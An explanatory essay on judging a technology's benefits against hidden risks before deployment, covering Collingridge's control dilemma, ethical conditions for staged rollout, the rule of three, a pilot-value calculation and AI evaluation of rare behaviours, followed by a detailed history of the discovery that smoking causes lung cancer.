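# Weighing the benefits of transformative AI against its risks before deployment, and why some harms appear only in use

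## What has to be decided before a technology is used

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Whoever builds or regulates such a system has to judge whether its benefits justify its risks before anybody has much experience of it. Doctors, chemists and engineers have faced this problem since before computers existed. They have had to accept or reject new technologies based on tests, and the tests have sometimes missed important effects.

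Deployment means putting a system to real use outside testing, whether by the public or by selected users. Tests before deployment can reveal a lot, but some harms appear only once many people use a technology, use it for years, or use it in ways its makers never tried. A hidden harm is one that exists or will follow from use, but that tests before deployment did not reveal.

The people in charge have four options: release the technology to everyone at once, deploy it in stages, wait, or refuse it permanently. Immediate release brings the benefits soonest but exposes everyone to whatever is wrong with the technology. Staged deployment releases it to a growing number of users or settings, with a decision at each step to expand, hold or withdraw. Waiting gives up some benefits in return for information that arrives with time, through research or through delayed effects in people already exposed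 (learning by waiting). But some information comes only from using more of the technology (learning by doing). Permanent refusal rules out the harm but gives up the benefits, and perhaps the chance to find out whether the fear was right.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a pattern that favours early release, in which the benefits of an innovation tend to be foreseen, concrete, immediate and easy for private owners to collect, while the harms tend to be unforeseen, diffuse, late and shared. The innovation therefore has advocates from the start, but no one is arguing against it on the basis of harms that are still hidden.

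### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

If decision-makers knew every possible outcome and its probability, they could choose among the four options by calculation. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 review of hazards that regulators were slow to control, distinguishes this situation from two others in which decision-makers know less.

*Risk* means known outcomes with known probabilities. In the agency's example, researchers knew by 1965 that asbestos caused lung disease and cancer, and how often. *Uncertainty* means known outcomes with unknown probabilities. Regulators have known since 1969 that antibiotics in animal feed might breed resistance that reaches humans, but they have had no sound way to estimate the probability. *Ignorance* means outcomes nobody has thought of. Before 1974 nobody had proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in refrigerators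 and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer.

The agency's table also lists asbestos under ignorance, because nobody had linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, before 1959. The three terms describe what people know about a technology, so a technology can move from one to another within a few years without itself changing.

Decision-makers can partly prepare for harms nobody has imagined by considering how far a deployment or its damage could be undone. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of the same review, recommends looking at this irreversibility. Chemists knew early on that chlorofluorocarbons and some other synthetic chemicals persist in the environment and spread easily, so they could have deduced that any problem would take many years to go away. It is therefore sometimes possible to estimate how long a mistake would last without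 knowing what the mistake is. The chapter also distinguishes ignorance throughout society from cases where somebody has the relevant information but the decision-makers do not. Ignorance throughout society calls for research and for more diverse and adaptable technologies and decisions. Most of the chapter's case studies include the other kind, which better communication could have fixed.

### The control dilemma

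In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of why early decisions about technology go wrong. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

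*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908, changing the design or use of cars would have been simple, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Now everyone can see these effects, but cars are hard to change because so much else depends on them. Collingridge called this growing interdependence entrenchment. To change one developed technology, people must also change many others.

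Most responses to Collingridge's dilemma try to improve prediction. He thought this hopeless for new technologies, because people must decide in ignorance, with no probabilities to work with. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is "corrigible" when those responsible can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage, which they can soon repair.

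Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain what the advice involves in practice. It favours keeping several technical options open, so that society does not rely on one. It also favours a low control cost, which is the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, it favours options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice was wrong. Many small units are better than a few large ones. Collingridge's warning signs of inflexibility were long lead times, large unit size, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Examples included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Collingridge accepted that flexibility costs money.

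Croy's main objection concerns the cost of catching errors. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring it either. A developer cannot spend the whole budget on catching errors, and deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how frequent and severe they will be. Collingridge holds that this cannot be predicted. Croy argues that under complete ignorance there is no reason to prefer any path, including the corrigible one. In Croy's view, most technologies lie somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. An electric car in 1990, for example, was far more predictable than a petrol car in 1908. Croy's own recommendation is weaker, that at least some of the versions under development should be easy to correct.

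This objection seems right against the strongest form of Collingridge's claim, which the historical record also counts against. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of regulation and finds the dilemma real but often mild. Many new technologies do harm through familiar mechanisms such as combustion or toxic waste, which experts can analyse without waiting for the technology to mature. Nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the worst case, has killed far fewer people than its critics feared. The article attributes about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected cancer deaths to Chernobyl, and none to radiation from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It credits the low death toll to layers of redundant safety equipment and to the small number of competent organisations that run the plants and learn from one another's failures.

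The same article lists where control has gone badly: newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people and governments respond to an innovation, and diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. Transformative AI fits at least the last two descriptions, so the success with reactors offers only limited reassurance that AI can be controlled.

### Introducing a technology as an experiment

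If prediction is unreliable and full entrenchment is dangerous, a natural middle course is to introduce the technology gradually and watch its effects. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) sets out what would make this acceptable. Van de Poel calls a technology *experimental* if there is too little operational experience with it to assess its social benefits and risks straightforwardly from experience. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental with respect to some of its effects and not others. For example, fifty years of running reactors has provided a lot of experience with nuclear energy but very little with storing its waste, which has to stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

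Introducing such a technology amounts to an experiment on society. Van de Poel doubts that informed consent, the best-known rule for medical experiments on people, can be applied to technology. Developers often cannot identify everyone their technology might affect, requiring individual consent would give each of those people a veto, and the information they need to consent may not exist yet. Van de Poel therefore starts from four broader principles of medical ethics (avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy, be just), checks how three codes for research on human subjects apply them, and derives sixteen conditions for technology.

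| | Condition, in brief | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No other reasonable way remains to learn about risks and benefits | Avoiding harm |
| 2 | Somebody monitors data and risks, with care for privacy | Avoiding harm |
| 3 | Those in charge are able and willing to adapt or stop | Avoiding harm |
| 4 | They contain risks as far as they reasonably can | Avoiding harm |
| 5 | They scale up deliberately, to limit harm and to learn more | Avoiding harm |
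| 6 | The set-up stays flexible and avoids lock-in | Avoiding harm |
| 7 | The experiment does not undermine resilience | Avoiding harm |
| 8 | It is reasonable to expect social benefits | Doing good |
| 9 | Responsibilities are clear, from setting up to stopping | Doing good |
| 10 | The people exposed have information about the experiment | Autonomy |
| 11 | Democratically legitimate bodies approve it | Autonomy |
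| 12 | The people exposed can influence how it runs | Autonomy |
| 13 | They can withdraw | Autonomy |
| 14 | Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or gain particularly | Justice |
| 15 | Hazards and benefits fall fairly | Justice |
| 16 | Harm is reversible or, failing that, brings compensation | Justice |

Learning depends mainly on conditions 2, 5 and 9. Without monitoring nobody notices the harm, without gradual scaling everyone is exposed to it at once, and without clear responsibilities a report of harm may not reach anyone who has to act on it. A trained experimenter does this work in medicine, but companies, engineers and governments share it when a technology enters society, so van de Poel asks them to divide it in advance. Condition 1 also concerns knowledge, since it requires laboratory and field tests before a technology is tried on the public.

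Conditions 14 to 16 concern fairness to the people exposed, who would otherwise bear the dangers while others receive the benefits. Conditions 10 to 13 replace individual consent, and 12 and 13 also protect minorities from a majority that approves an experiment at their expense. Withdrawal looks like the hardest condition to meet, because a technology can affect people who never chose to use it.

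Van de Poel's condition 8 is weaker than the corresponding requirement in medical codes, which is that benefits outweigh risks. It requires only a reasonable expectation of some social benefit, because weighing benefits against risks takes fairly accurate knowledge of both, and that knowledge is usually missing for experimental technology. On this view, nobody can finish the weighing before release. Van de Poel also treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist.

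They leave a good deal open in practice, such as how large each step should be. In *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, Dekker, Bredeweg, van de Poel and colleagues (2025) try to fill in some of these details for AI in schools. They propose starting with consultation about likely effects, then running small controlled tests of a prototype, and then field experiments with representative samples. They recommend this sequence for software that only assists a teacher and would make it compulsory once the teacher hands oversight to the software.

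### What a clean record is worth: the rule of three

Each step of such a sequence ends with a count of the harms seen so far, which is often zero and can be mistaken for evidence of safety. According to the European Environment Agency, after the cattle disease BSE appeared in Britain in 1986, the government kept citing a lack of evidence for certain dangers when nobody was looking for that evidence. Research on whether cows passed the disease to their calves began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did.

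When people do look and still find nothing, statistics can set a limit on the danger that remains. Suppose that each trial (a patient, an operation, a question put to an AI model) causes harm with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now look for the largest *p* at which a clean record would still turn up 5 per cent of the time:

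(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if no harm appears in *n* independent trials, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. The last column below shows this limit applied to a service with a billion uses a day.

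| Trials without harm | Highest rate still compatible | Harms a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 3,000 |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) used the rule to caution fellow surgeons. They credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and a co-author, and applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The highest true rate compatible with these records ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

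The number 3 depends on a convention. The lecture notes *Detecting a single event* (2013) show that a two-sided interval, which puts 2.5 per cent in each tail, gives an upper limit of 3.6 per cent for 100 clean trials. The assumptions behind the rule matter much more. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. The formula includes only the number of patients, but watching a million people for a month reveals almost nothing about a disease that takes twenty years to develop.

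People can also easily mistake the limit for an estimate. Drug regulators use 3/*n* to assign a frequency to side effects that surface only after a drug is on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some of them look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a 95 per cent limit, adopted out of caution, may backfire when used in a decision calculation. It recommends combining the trial data with everything else known about the hazard and using the whole range of plausible rates in the calculation. This is good advice where relevant experience exists, but for an experimental technology there may be little to combine with the trial data.

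AI models are tested on far fewer queries than they receive in use. An evaluation is a test of an AI system's abilities or behaviour, usually before release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models can receive billions a day. The paper also presents a way to forecast rare behaviour from a small test. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that has drawn only refusals may still have a small chance of drawing a dangerous answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues measured that chance for every query in the test, took the ten highest values, and found that on a suitable scale these rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They extended the line to forecast the highest chance of a dangerous answer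 from any query in a much larger set.

In one comparison, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the truth. Their method underestimated the risk of the worst query 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. The method improves on counting failures, but it assumes that the test queries resemble what users will ask and that the testers already know which behaviour to look for. It therefore hardly helps to find harms that no one has anticipated.

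### A worked example of a pilot

A small calculation shows what releasing in stages can buy. Let a technology be worth +100 to society if it is sound, with probability 0.9, and −1,000 if it carries a hidden harm, with probability 0.1. Releasing it to everyone at once has an expected value of

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 90 − 100 = −10.

Refusing it is worth 0, so refusal beats immediate release, even though the technology is very probably good.

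Now try it on 1 per cent of users first. Assume that the pilot reveals the truth and that, if the news is bad, the developer withdraws the technology with only 1 per cent of the damage done, a loss of 10. If the news is good, everyone gets it. The value becomes

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 90 − 1 = +89.

Perfect information before anyone used the technology would have yielded +90, so the pilot provides nearly all the value that information could add in this case.

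Pilots are fallible. Let *m* be the probability that the pilot misses a harm that is there, so that general release follows and the full loss of 1,000 with it. The expected value is then

90 − 0.1 × [1,000*m* + 10(1 − *m*)] = 89 − 99*m*.

The pilot's value stays positive until *m*, the chance that it misses the harm, reaches about 0.9. A pilot that misses the harm half the time is still worth 39.5.

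The formula behind the rule of three gives *m*, the probability that the pilot misses the harm. Suppose that the harm affects one user in 10,000 and that a single case is enough for people to recognise it. With 1,000 users in the pilot, *m* is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, and the value is slightly below zero. With 10,000 users, *m* falls to about 0.37 and the value rises to about 53. With 30,000 users, the value is about 84. The pilot is 1 per cent of all users in each case, so the differences come from the absolute number of people in it.

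Early detection is no use if the damage has already escaped. Suppose that the pilot always finds the harm, but that by then the whole loss of 1,000 is under way and nobody can stop it. The value is 90 − 100 = −10 again, the same as for releasing to everyone. If *s* is the share of the full damage that happens even when the pilot finds the harm, a single formula covers all these cases:

value = −10 + 100 × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *s*).

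A pilot therefore needs both detection (1 − *m*) and containment (1 − *s*). Because the two are multiplied, a high value for one cannot make up for the absence of the other. The pilot is better than refusal only if the product exceeds 0.1.

The formula also resolves part of Croy's objection. Neither factor can be negative, so a pilot with no drawbacks is never worse than immediate release, and we can know this without forecasting *m* or *s*. Choosing between a pilot and refusal does require a forecast, so Croy's objection still holds for that choice. Real pilots also have drawbacks. They delay the benefits and produce false alarms. If one in ten pilots of a sound technology gave a false alarm, the value would fall by about 9. Formal models of the speed of deployment include such drawbacks and let the size of each step vary.

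A larger pilot helps detect rare harms, but it does little to detect harms that appear long after exposure. A pilot of cigarettes, however large, would have missed lung cancer unless it had run for decades. A pilot also fails to contain a technology that can persist after the trial ends, such as a gas that stays in the atmosphere or an AI model whose files outsiders have copied.

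## Cigarettes: accepted by doctors, then shown to kill

More people smoked cigarettes, and for longer, than any pilot study could have arranged, yet researchers did not establish that smoking caused lung cancer until the 1950s. Proctor estimates in *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* that smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century. Unlike the harm from the first rotavirus vaccine, which was too rare for its trials to show, the harm from cigarettes was common but appeared late.

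### How doctors came to accept smoking

Doctors had not agreed that tobacco was harmful when the cigarette arrived. *Polonium and Lung Cancer* reports that the first edition of the *Merck Manual*, a handbook for physicians, suggested smoking as a treatment for bronchitis and asthma. *Tobacco and the Doctor* (1909), a note in a medical journal, called it a "still unsettled question" whether tobacco was good or bad for its users.

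In the United States, the loudest early opponents of cigarettes were temperance campaigners, religious leaders and health reformers, who worried mainly about morals and the young. The U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) reports that 15 states banned the sale, manufacture, possession or use of cigarettes in the first two decades of the 20th century. Doctors tended to keep their distance from this movement. In 1929 Surgeon General Hugh Cumming warned that heavy smoking caused nervousness and insomnia in young women, but he smoked and did not want to be taken for a reformer.

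By the middle of the century, most men in Britain and the United States smoked. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) reports that 80 per cent of British men smoked in 1950. According to the National Cancer Institute, American physicians and dentists smoked at least as much as other men. In a 1954 survey of Massachusetts physicians, nearly 52 per cent said they smoked regularly, and over 30 per cent said they smoked a pack or more a day.

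Those figures for Massachusetts come from Gardner and Brandt (2006), *The Doctors' Choice Is America's Choice*, a history of how tobacco companies used physicians in their advertising. The American Tobacco Company started the practice. In 1926, 1927 and 1928 its advertising agency sent doctors cartons of Lucky Strikes and asked whether they found them "less irritating to sensitive and tender throats than other cigarettes", after telling them in the covering letter that many people did. In an advertisement of November 1927, preserved in the tobacco archive of CSTS, the company announced that 11,105 doctors said Lucky Strikes prevented throat irritation, although the survey had asked only whether they were less irritating than other brands. By 1930 the number in the advertisements had risen to 20,679.

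Lucky Strike advertisements also promised to keep women slim, and Camel advertisements claimed that the cigarettes helped digestion and gave energy. The makers of Kool, a menthol brand, offered nose and throat specialists cigarettes to hand out to patients with colds. Philip Morris paid for research in which two Columbia University scientists injected a moistening additive into rabbits' eyes and concluded that it irritated them less than the usual additive did. Researchers not funded by Philip Morris disputed the finding.

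The best-known campaign began in January 1946, when R. J. Reynolds announced that more doctors smoked Camels than any other cigarette and cited a survey of 113,597 physicians. Employees of its advertising agency had questioned doctors at conferences and in their offices, apparently just after giving many of them free Camels. Reynolds executives privately told the agency never to suggest that doctors recommended Camels or thought them healthy, but the advertisements only needed to show a trusted doctor smoking.

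In 1949 Reynolds went further and advertised something like a trial. The company said that throat specialists had examined Camel smokers every week and found "not one single case of throat irritation". It invited readers to run their own 30-day test. Even if the doctors reported honestly, a month of throat examinations could reveal only effects that appear within a month. Many physicians then thought that chronic irritation caused cancer, so a clean result on irritation could reassure people about cancer without providing any information about it.

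The *Journal of the American Medical Association* carried cigarette advertisements from 1933 to 1953, according to CSTS's *Diabetic Bread, Goat's Milk Formula, Soda, Suntan Lamps, and Cigarettes*. Gardner and Brandt note that this income helped keep medical organisations solvent during the Depression. The association stopped taking the advertisements on 1 January 1954, but it had not concluded that smoking was dangerous. According to the U.S. Surgeon General, drug companies had complained that the journal checked their medical claims thoroughly but let cigarette makers' claims pass.

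Some doctors had objected long before. Isaac Adler, who wrote the first monograph on lung cancer in 1912, mentioned tobacco as a possible cause but said the matter was not ready for judgment. CSTS's *Medicine and Health* lists a 1928 article by Lombard and Doering that implicated smoking in cancer, and a 1938 article in *Science* in which Raymond Pearl linked smoking to early death. The most direct warning came in 1939 from the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey. When Ochsner was a medical student, his teachers had him watch the autopsy of a lung cancer patient because the disease was so rare. By the 1930s he was operating on many lung cancer patients, and he and DeBakey wrote that the increase in smoking and inhaling was "probably a responsible factor".

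### Why mass use did not reveal the harm

The main obstacle was latency, the time between exposure and visible harm. Reynolds introduced Camels, the first modern blended American cigarette, in 1913, and Proctor puts the average delay between smoking and death at about 25 years. Most deaths from smoking in the 1910s and 1920s would therefore have come in the 1930s and 1940s, when the habit was already widespread. In England and Wales, recorded lung cancer deaths rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947.

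This rise was clear in the statistics, but it had several possible explanations. Some experts thought doctors had merely become better at recognising the disease. Others blamed tar from newly surfaced roads, car exhaust, factory smoke, poison gas in the First World War or the influenza pandemic of 1918. Several of these had increased over the same years as smoking, so nobody could identify the cause from national trends.

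Doctors also could not easily compare smokers with non-smokers, because they met so few non-smokers. In the American Cancer Society's follow-up study of the 1950s, lung cancer killed about 127 in 100,000 older men a year among those who smoked only cigarettes, and about 13 in 100,000 among those who had never smoked. At those rates, a doctor with 400 such smokers would see one die of lung cancer about every two years, while a doctor with 50 non-smokers would wait about 150 years for a death. The smokers' risk was about ten times as high, but a doctor would see only an occasional death and several hundred smokers who seemed fine.

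Doctors at the time put great trust in this kind of experience. Gardner and Brandt describe a widespread belief that the risk of smoking varied from person to person, so physicians should judge it patient by patient and advise cutting down once symptoms appeared. That approach may work for a cough, but it fails for a disease that causes symptoms only when it is already likely to kill. Doctors gave less weight to statistical arguments. In Britain, Sir Ernest Kennaway examined death certificates in the 1930s and pointed to cigarettes, but according to *Medicine and the Public* the work had little influence because many doctors did not accept correlations as an explanation. As late as September 1958, The Spectator described the evidence as "statistical rather than clinical".

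Doctors also had a personal reason to doubt the danger. Thun observes in *When truth is unwelcome* that most doctors and scientists smoked and were as unreceptive to the evidence as the public. Richard Doll, who did as much as anyone to change their minds, thought that people were less able to see smoking as a threat because it was so common.

### The case-control studies of 1950

Five studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer appeared in 1950. They used a then-unfamiliar method, the case-control study. Researchers ask about the past of people who already have a disease (the cases) and of similar people who do not (the controls). This method suits diseases that develop slowly, because the decades of exposure have already happened and researchers don't have to wait for them.

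Ernst Wynder began one of the two largest studies as a medical student, after watching the autopsy of a man whose widow said he had smoked two packs a day. His senior partner, Evarts Graham, was a leading chest surgeon and heavy smoker who saw little need for the study. Among 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3 per cent were non-smokers and 51.2 per cent had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day for twenty years. Wynder and Graham estimated that in a hospital population of the same ages, 14.6 per cent would be non-smokers and 19.1 per cent would smoke that heavily. Graham gave up smoking in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

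Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who also smoked and at first thought road tar and exhaust were likelier causes, ran the British study. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) describe how twenty London hospitals notified them of cancer patients between April 1948 and October 1949. For each lung cancer patient, an interviewer also questioned a patient without cancer, of the same sex and five-year age group, at the same hospital where possible. The study counted anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker. The men divided as follows.

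| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 | 649 |
| Men without cancer | 622 | 27 | 649 |

At first sight the difference is small, since 99.7 per cent of the first group smoked and 95.8 per cent of the second. The comparison that matters is between the odds. Among men with lung cancer, the odds of being a smoker were 647 to 2, or about 324 to 1. Among the controls they were 622 to 27, or about 23 to 1. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

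(647 × 27) / (622 × 2) ≈ 14.

A smoker's actual chance of lung cancer cannot be calculated from the table, because Doll and Hill chose to interview equal numbers of men with and without the disease. The odds ratio avoids this problem because it is the same whether one compares the odds of smoking between sick and healthy men or the odds of sickness between smokers and non-smokers. For an uncommon disease, the odds of falling ill are nearly equal to the risk, so a ratio of 14 means that smokers had roughly fourteen times the non-smokers' risk.

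The estimate is imprecise because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers. A worked answer from San José State University gives a 95 per cent interval of 3.5 to 122. Even the lower end would be a large effect, and lung cancer was also linked to the amount smoked, which doesn't depend on those two men. Among male smokers, 26 per cent of the lung cancer patients smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 per cent of the controls. Doll and Hill made some assumptions about how much Londoners smoked, which they called speculative, and estimated that the risk rose in simple proportion to the amount, to about fifty times the non-smokers' level for people who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day.

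The interviewers nearly always knew who had cancer and might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. The data happened to contain a test of this. Hospitals had wrongly reported that 209 patients had lung cancer, and the interviewers believed this when they questioned them. The smoking habits of these 209 resembled those of the other patients without lung cancer, so the interviewers' expectations had not produced the result. Doll and Hill also found that patients with other chest diseases had not exaggerated their smoking. They could not think of a common cause that might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer 20 to 50 years later, and they concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing the disease.

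### The cohort results of 1954

Critics could still say that sick people remember their habits differently. A cohort study avoids this by asking healthy people first and then recording who dies. In 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to British doctors, whom they could trace easily through the medical register. According to *Mortality in relation to smoking*, a later report on the study, 34,440 men, about 69 per cent of the male doctors then alive, sent usable replies. The American Cancer Society started a larger study of about 180,000 older men.

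Both teams published in June 1954. The American researchers announced that heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar men who did not smoke, and the British results agreed. After four and a half years, Doll and Hill could compare doctors by how much they smoked. Lung cancer killed 7 in 100,000 non-smokers a year, 47 in 100,000 light smokers and 86 in 100,000 moderate smokers, and the rate was higher still among heavy smokers.

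The disease takes decades to develop, but it showed up in less than three years of observation, only because the participants had been smoking since their youth. The same study of new smokers would have found almost nothing.

Even these studies took half a century to measure the full harm. When Doll published the 50-year results, Cancer Research UK's *50 year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004) reported that the overall risks were much greater than originally suspected. British men born in the first decades of the twentieth century were the first population in which researchers could assess the full hazard directly. Smokers who stopped at 30 regained about ten years of life expectancy, and those who stopped at 60 regained about three.

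### Fisher's objection and Cornfield's reply

The most distinguished sceptic was R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics. In letters collected as Fisher (1959), *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, he granted that the early work made "a good prima facie case" for further investigation but denied that it had settled anything. He pointed out that smoking and cancer could be associated without smoking causing cancer. The early stages of the disease might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke, or a common cause, such as genes, might produce both the wish to smoke and the cancer.

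Fisher offered evidence for the second idea. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958) he compared German male twins. Twelve of 51 identical pairs differed clearly in their smoking, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs, so genes seemed to influence the habit. When a critic suggested that identical twins copy each other, Fisher replied in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with data on mostly female twins. Of 27 identical pairs separated around birth, 4 had different habits, about the same proportion as among pairs brought up together.

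Fisher also pointed to two facts that seemed to count against smoking as the cause. In Doll and Hill's data, the lung cancer patients said slightly less often than the controls that they inhaled (62 against 67 per cent), and Fisher remarked that anyone who blamed cigarettes should also believe that inhaling was protective. Lung cancer was also rising faster among men than among women, although it was women who had recently taken up smoking in large numbers.

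The twin data do suggest that genes affect smoking, but they include nothing about cancer, so they don't show that the same genes cause both. The inhaling result was puzzling, although Doll and Hill had already found that the difference became insignificant when they compared the cancer patients with everyone else they had interviewed. The point about women fails because lung cancer appears long after people start smoking. Most women old enough to get lung cancer in 1950 had never smoked or had only recently begun, so any deaths from their smoking were still to come. Fisher also conceded that genes could not explain why lung cancer had increased over time.

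The general objection remained, since no amount of counting can rule out every hidden common cause. But the statistician Jerome Cornfield saw that one can calculate how strong such a cause would have to be to explain the link. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues published the argument, which needs only a little algebra, in their 1959 review *Smoking and lung cancer* (reprinted 2009).

Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. Let a share *a* of smokers have the trait, and a smaller share *b* of non-smokers. Taking the risk of a person without the trait as 1, the average risk is 1 + *a*(*k* − 1) among smokers and 1 + *b*(*k* − 1) among non-smokers. The ratio an investigator would observe is

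*R* = [1 + *a*(*k* − 1)] / [1 + *b*(*k* − 1)].

As *k* grows, *R* rises towards *a*/*b* but never exceeds it. Suppose 30 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have the trait, making it three times as common among smokers. Smokers will appear to have 2.3 times the non-smokers' risk if the trait multiplies risk by 20, and 2.98 times if it multiplies risk by 1,000. The apparent ratio cannot exceed 3, however much the trait raises the risk.

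A hidden trait that explains the whole association must therefore be more common among smokers than non-smokers by at least the same ratio as their risk of lung cancer. If smokers have ten times the risk and 5 per cent of non-smokers had Fisher's gene, at least half of all smokers would need to have it. If more than 10 per cent of non-smokers had it, the explanation would be impossible, because more than 100 per cent of smokers would need it. The gene would also have to raise the risk of lung cancer at least tenfold by itself, be more common among heavy smokers than light ones, and be rarer among people who gave up. Each of those last two patterns is a further condition the gene would have to meet, though Fisher regarded them as merely restating the original association.

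Such a trait could still exist under Cornfield's result, but a critic would have to identify one strong enough to explain the link, not just imagine a common cause. The 1959 review observed that "no such agent has been found or suggested". StatsChat (2013) notes that later studies of twins, and others that measured genes directly, found genetic differences too weak to explain the link.

### Acceptance, and two kinds of doubt

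Expert bodies accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer sooner than most doctors did. In 1954 the American Cancer Society's board acknowledged an association without dissent, and health authorities in several European countries reached similar conclusions. In 1959 Surgeon General Leroy Burney named smoking as the principal cause of the increase in lung cancer, and in 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians called it a cause of the disease. Yet when the American Cancer Society polled US doctors in 1960, only a third agreed that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer, and 43 per cent said they smoked regularly.

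In January 1964 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General, who had taken care to choose members neither side could call biased, published *Smoking and Health*. The committee set out five tests for deciding when an association is causal. The association should be consistent across studies, strong, specific to the disease and coherent with other knowledge, and exposure should come first. The committee concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men and that the evidence for women pointed the same way. It had no randomised trial, which would have meant assigning people to smoke for decades. In *The Case Against the Cigarette*, an article in *The Nation*, the epidemiologist Abraham Lilienfeld defended a practical definition for such situations, in which a cause is a factor whose removal would make the disease less frequent.

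Proctor considers the 1964 report an anticlimax, because scientists had settled the question by the end of the 1950s. The 1959 review argued that people would generally have treated the danger as beyond dispute if the same evidence had concerned a new substance, without hundreds of millions of addicted users and a large industry skilled in persuasion. The entrenchment Collingridge described affected belief here as well as policy.

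Some of the doubt in these years was honest. Doll and Hill doubted that smoking caused lung cancer until they saw their own results, and so did Graham. Fisher was a heavy smoker and took consulting fees from tobacco manufacturers, which gives some reason to discount his confidence. But he named specific alternative explanations, collected data on one of them and published it where others could criticize it. His position was reasonable in 1950 but hard to defend by 1959.

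The tobacco companies deliberately created doubt about the harm from smoking. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported that cigarette tar produced tumours on the shaved backs of mice, and tobacco shares fell sharply. On 14 December the heads of all but one of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they agreed to stop competing on health claims, jointly deny the harm and fund their own research. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and hired a respected scientist, Clarence Cook Little, to lead it and argue in public that whether smoking was harmful was still an open question.

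The companies asked the public to wait for an answer on whether smoking causes cancer, though some of them already had one. Proctor cites a confidential survey that Claude Teague wrote for Reynolds in 1953, which judged that clinical data were confirming the link. In the same year the American Tobacco Company secretly paid for animal tests to find out whether the leaf or the paper was causing cancer, and learned that it was the leaf. The campaign worked, at least for a time, and cigarette consumption per head recovered quickly from its dip in 1953 and 1954 and kept rising until the early 1960s. In 1972 the industry made a film called *Smoking and Health: The Need to Know*, and its own market research found that watching it cut the share of viewers who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer from 74.9 to 57.1 per cent.

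Honest doubters and paid ones can say the same things, and both sides in this dispute called for more research. But honest doubters, unlike paid ones, say which result would change their minds and publish whatever results they get.

### What a five-year pilot would have shown

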